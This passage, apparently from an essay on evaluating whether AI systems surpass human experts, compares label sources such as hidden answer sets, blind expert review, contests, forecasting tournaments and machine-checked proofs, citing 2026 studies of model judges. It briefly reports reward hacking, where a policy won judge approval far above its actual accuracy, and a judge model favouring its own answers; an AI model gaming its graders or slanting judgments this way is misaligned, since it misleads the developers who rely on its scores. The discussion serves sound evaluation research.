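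The limit of 2 also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. For example, a judge that can multiply but not factor may be far more accurate than the policy whose factors it checks. The limit also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias to reduce variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this by restricting the judge's true and false positive rates to a plausible range. Their best version had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative, roughly the same improvement as having 1.4 times as many labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

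The theorem also assumes that correct labels can be obtained, which is a more serious problem for claims to exceed human level. Lee and colleagues likewise assume that humans can tell whether an answer is right. If nobody can label any answers, a judge that doubles the value of each label doesn't help.

### Where the labels can come from

Five kinds of test can supply labels without relying on the judge. They differ in how far past human level they can measure.

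| Test | Source of ground truth | Highest bar it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden set of known answers | Whoever wrote the key | Best human performers |
| Expert review | Specialists' judgment | Everything humans have achieved, if specialists can recognise it |
| Contest | Official graders | Best human entrants |
| Forecasts | Later events | Best human forecasters |
| Machine-checked proof | A proof checker | Everything humans have achieved |

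A small hidden set of questions is the easiest way to detect reward hacking, as Zhou's comparison of approval with accuracy showed. With 100 questions and a policy that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is more than precise enough when approval exceeds accuracy by 70 points. Showing that a policy is slightly better than the best people takes far more labels. A margin of 1 point requires about 3,500, or about 2,100 with the help of the judge that is right 90% of the time. The questions also have to stay out of the training data, and usually somebody already knows the answers.

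### Expert review

Experts can assess work that has no answer key, but this takes a lot of their time. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 business problems, without knowing which model had written which answer. An answer counted as solving the problem if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general qualities and met at least 60% of a checklist. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the problems. Experts also wrote their own answers to 33 of the problems. On these, the experts solved 92.4% and Fable 5 solved 39.4%.

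The comparison favours the experts. They had rewritten each problem, about 30 times on average, until a weaker Claude model could meet no more than 60% of the checklist. They also wrote the checklists and the expert answers, so their answers met the criteria, as one would expect. Graders ranked the expert answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time, which is better evidence that it was good, although the graders had the checklists too.

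Two experts' rankings of the same answers had a correlation of only 0.34. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a higher correlation with individual experts, 0.47, and put the six models in the same order as the experts. But it exaggerated the differences between the models. On general qualities, it gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and gave the weakest model 2.72 where they gave 3.04.

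Other studies have found that judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with them was 0.59, though it did less well at judging whether the ideas were sound. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing pairs of research reports agreed with each other 58% of the time and with the judge 68% of the time.

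Such results do not show that the judge is better than an expert. Each expert has quirks, and a judge that gives a typical opinion avoids some of them. If the experts in *InsightPro* shared one underlying view and differed only by independent noise, a judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would correlate with each of them at √0.57, or about 0.75. GPT-6 Astra's correlation was well below that. The shared view could also be wrong, and low agreement among experts makes it hard for them to confirm that a model's work is better than their own.

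### Literature reviews that experts and a judge ranked differently

A judge that agrees with experts on one kind of work may disagree with them on another. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 researchers to compare literature reviews on AI topics they knew well, without knowing who or what wrote them. Reviews by AI systems won 208 of their 904 decisive comparisons with reviews by people, or 23%. In the researchers' votes, the human reviews ranked first for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's ranked second.

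A judge model, Qwen3-235B, then compared pairs from the same collection. Its verdicts put GPT-5.2 first and the human reviews eighth out of ten. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that several AI systems had far surpassed human researchers, even though the researchers preferred the human reviews.

On overall usefulness, pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time, while the judge agreed with experts 61% of the time, so taste alone doesn't explain the disagreement. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with the first 75% of the time, so using it to check the first would have given false reassurance. Zhao, Chen and colleagues think the judges rewarded fluency and polish, while the experts wanted a review to explain how lines of research relate and what is missing.

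Showing the judge examples of experts' past decisions and of research gaps that people had identified raised the correlation between its ranking and the experts' from 0.47 to 0.79. This makes the judge a better substitute for experts, but it can't show that a model has surpassed them in ways they would not recognise.

How well a judge agrees with experts also depends on the field. In *Before the Action* (2026), a judge's ranking of 16 models correlated at 0.97 with the experts' ranking in finance but only 0.53 in biomedicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges usually agreed with medical specialists about the best system but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.2).

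### Contests, forecasts and proofs

A contest compares a model with strong human performers on new problems, and its official graders have no part in the model's training. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official graders found errors that NVIDIA's own judges and an outside jury of models had missed. But a contest has a maximum score, so a system with full marks ties with the seven contestants who also got them, even if it is much better than they are.

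Forecasts have no such ceiling, because later events supply the labels even if no expert could have said which forecast was better. The answers also can't leak, since nobody knows them when the forecasts are made. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

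de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports a similar finding from the Forecasting Research Institute. In July, it announced that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. Neither result establishes that the two sides are equal, since a small lead for either would also fit the data. Each question has only one outcome, and an unlikely event can make a good forecast look bad, so detecting a small lead takes many questions and months of waiting.

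A single machine-checked proof of a theorem that nobody had proved goes beyond everything humans had achieved on that problem, so no large sample is needed. But it does not measure how often the model is right on other problems, or how much of the credit belongs to the people who worked with it.
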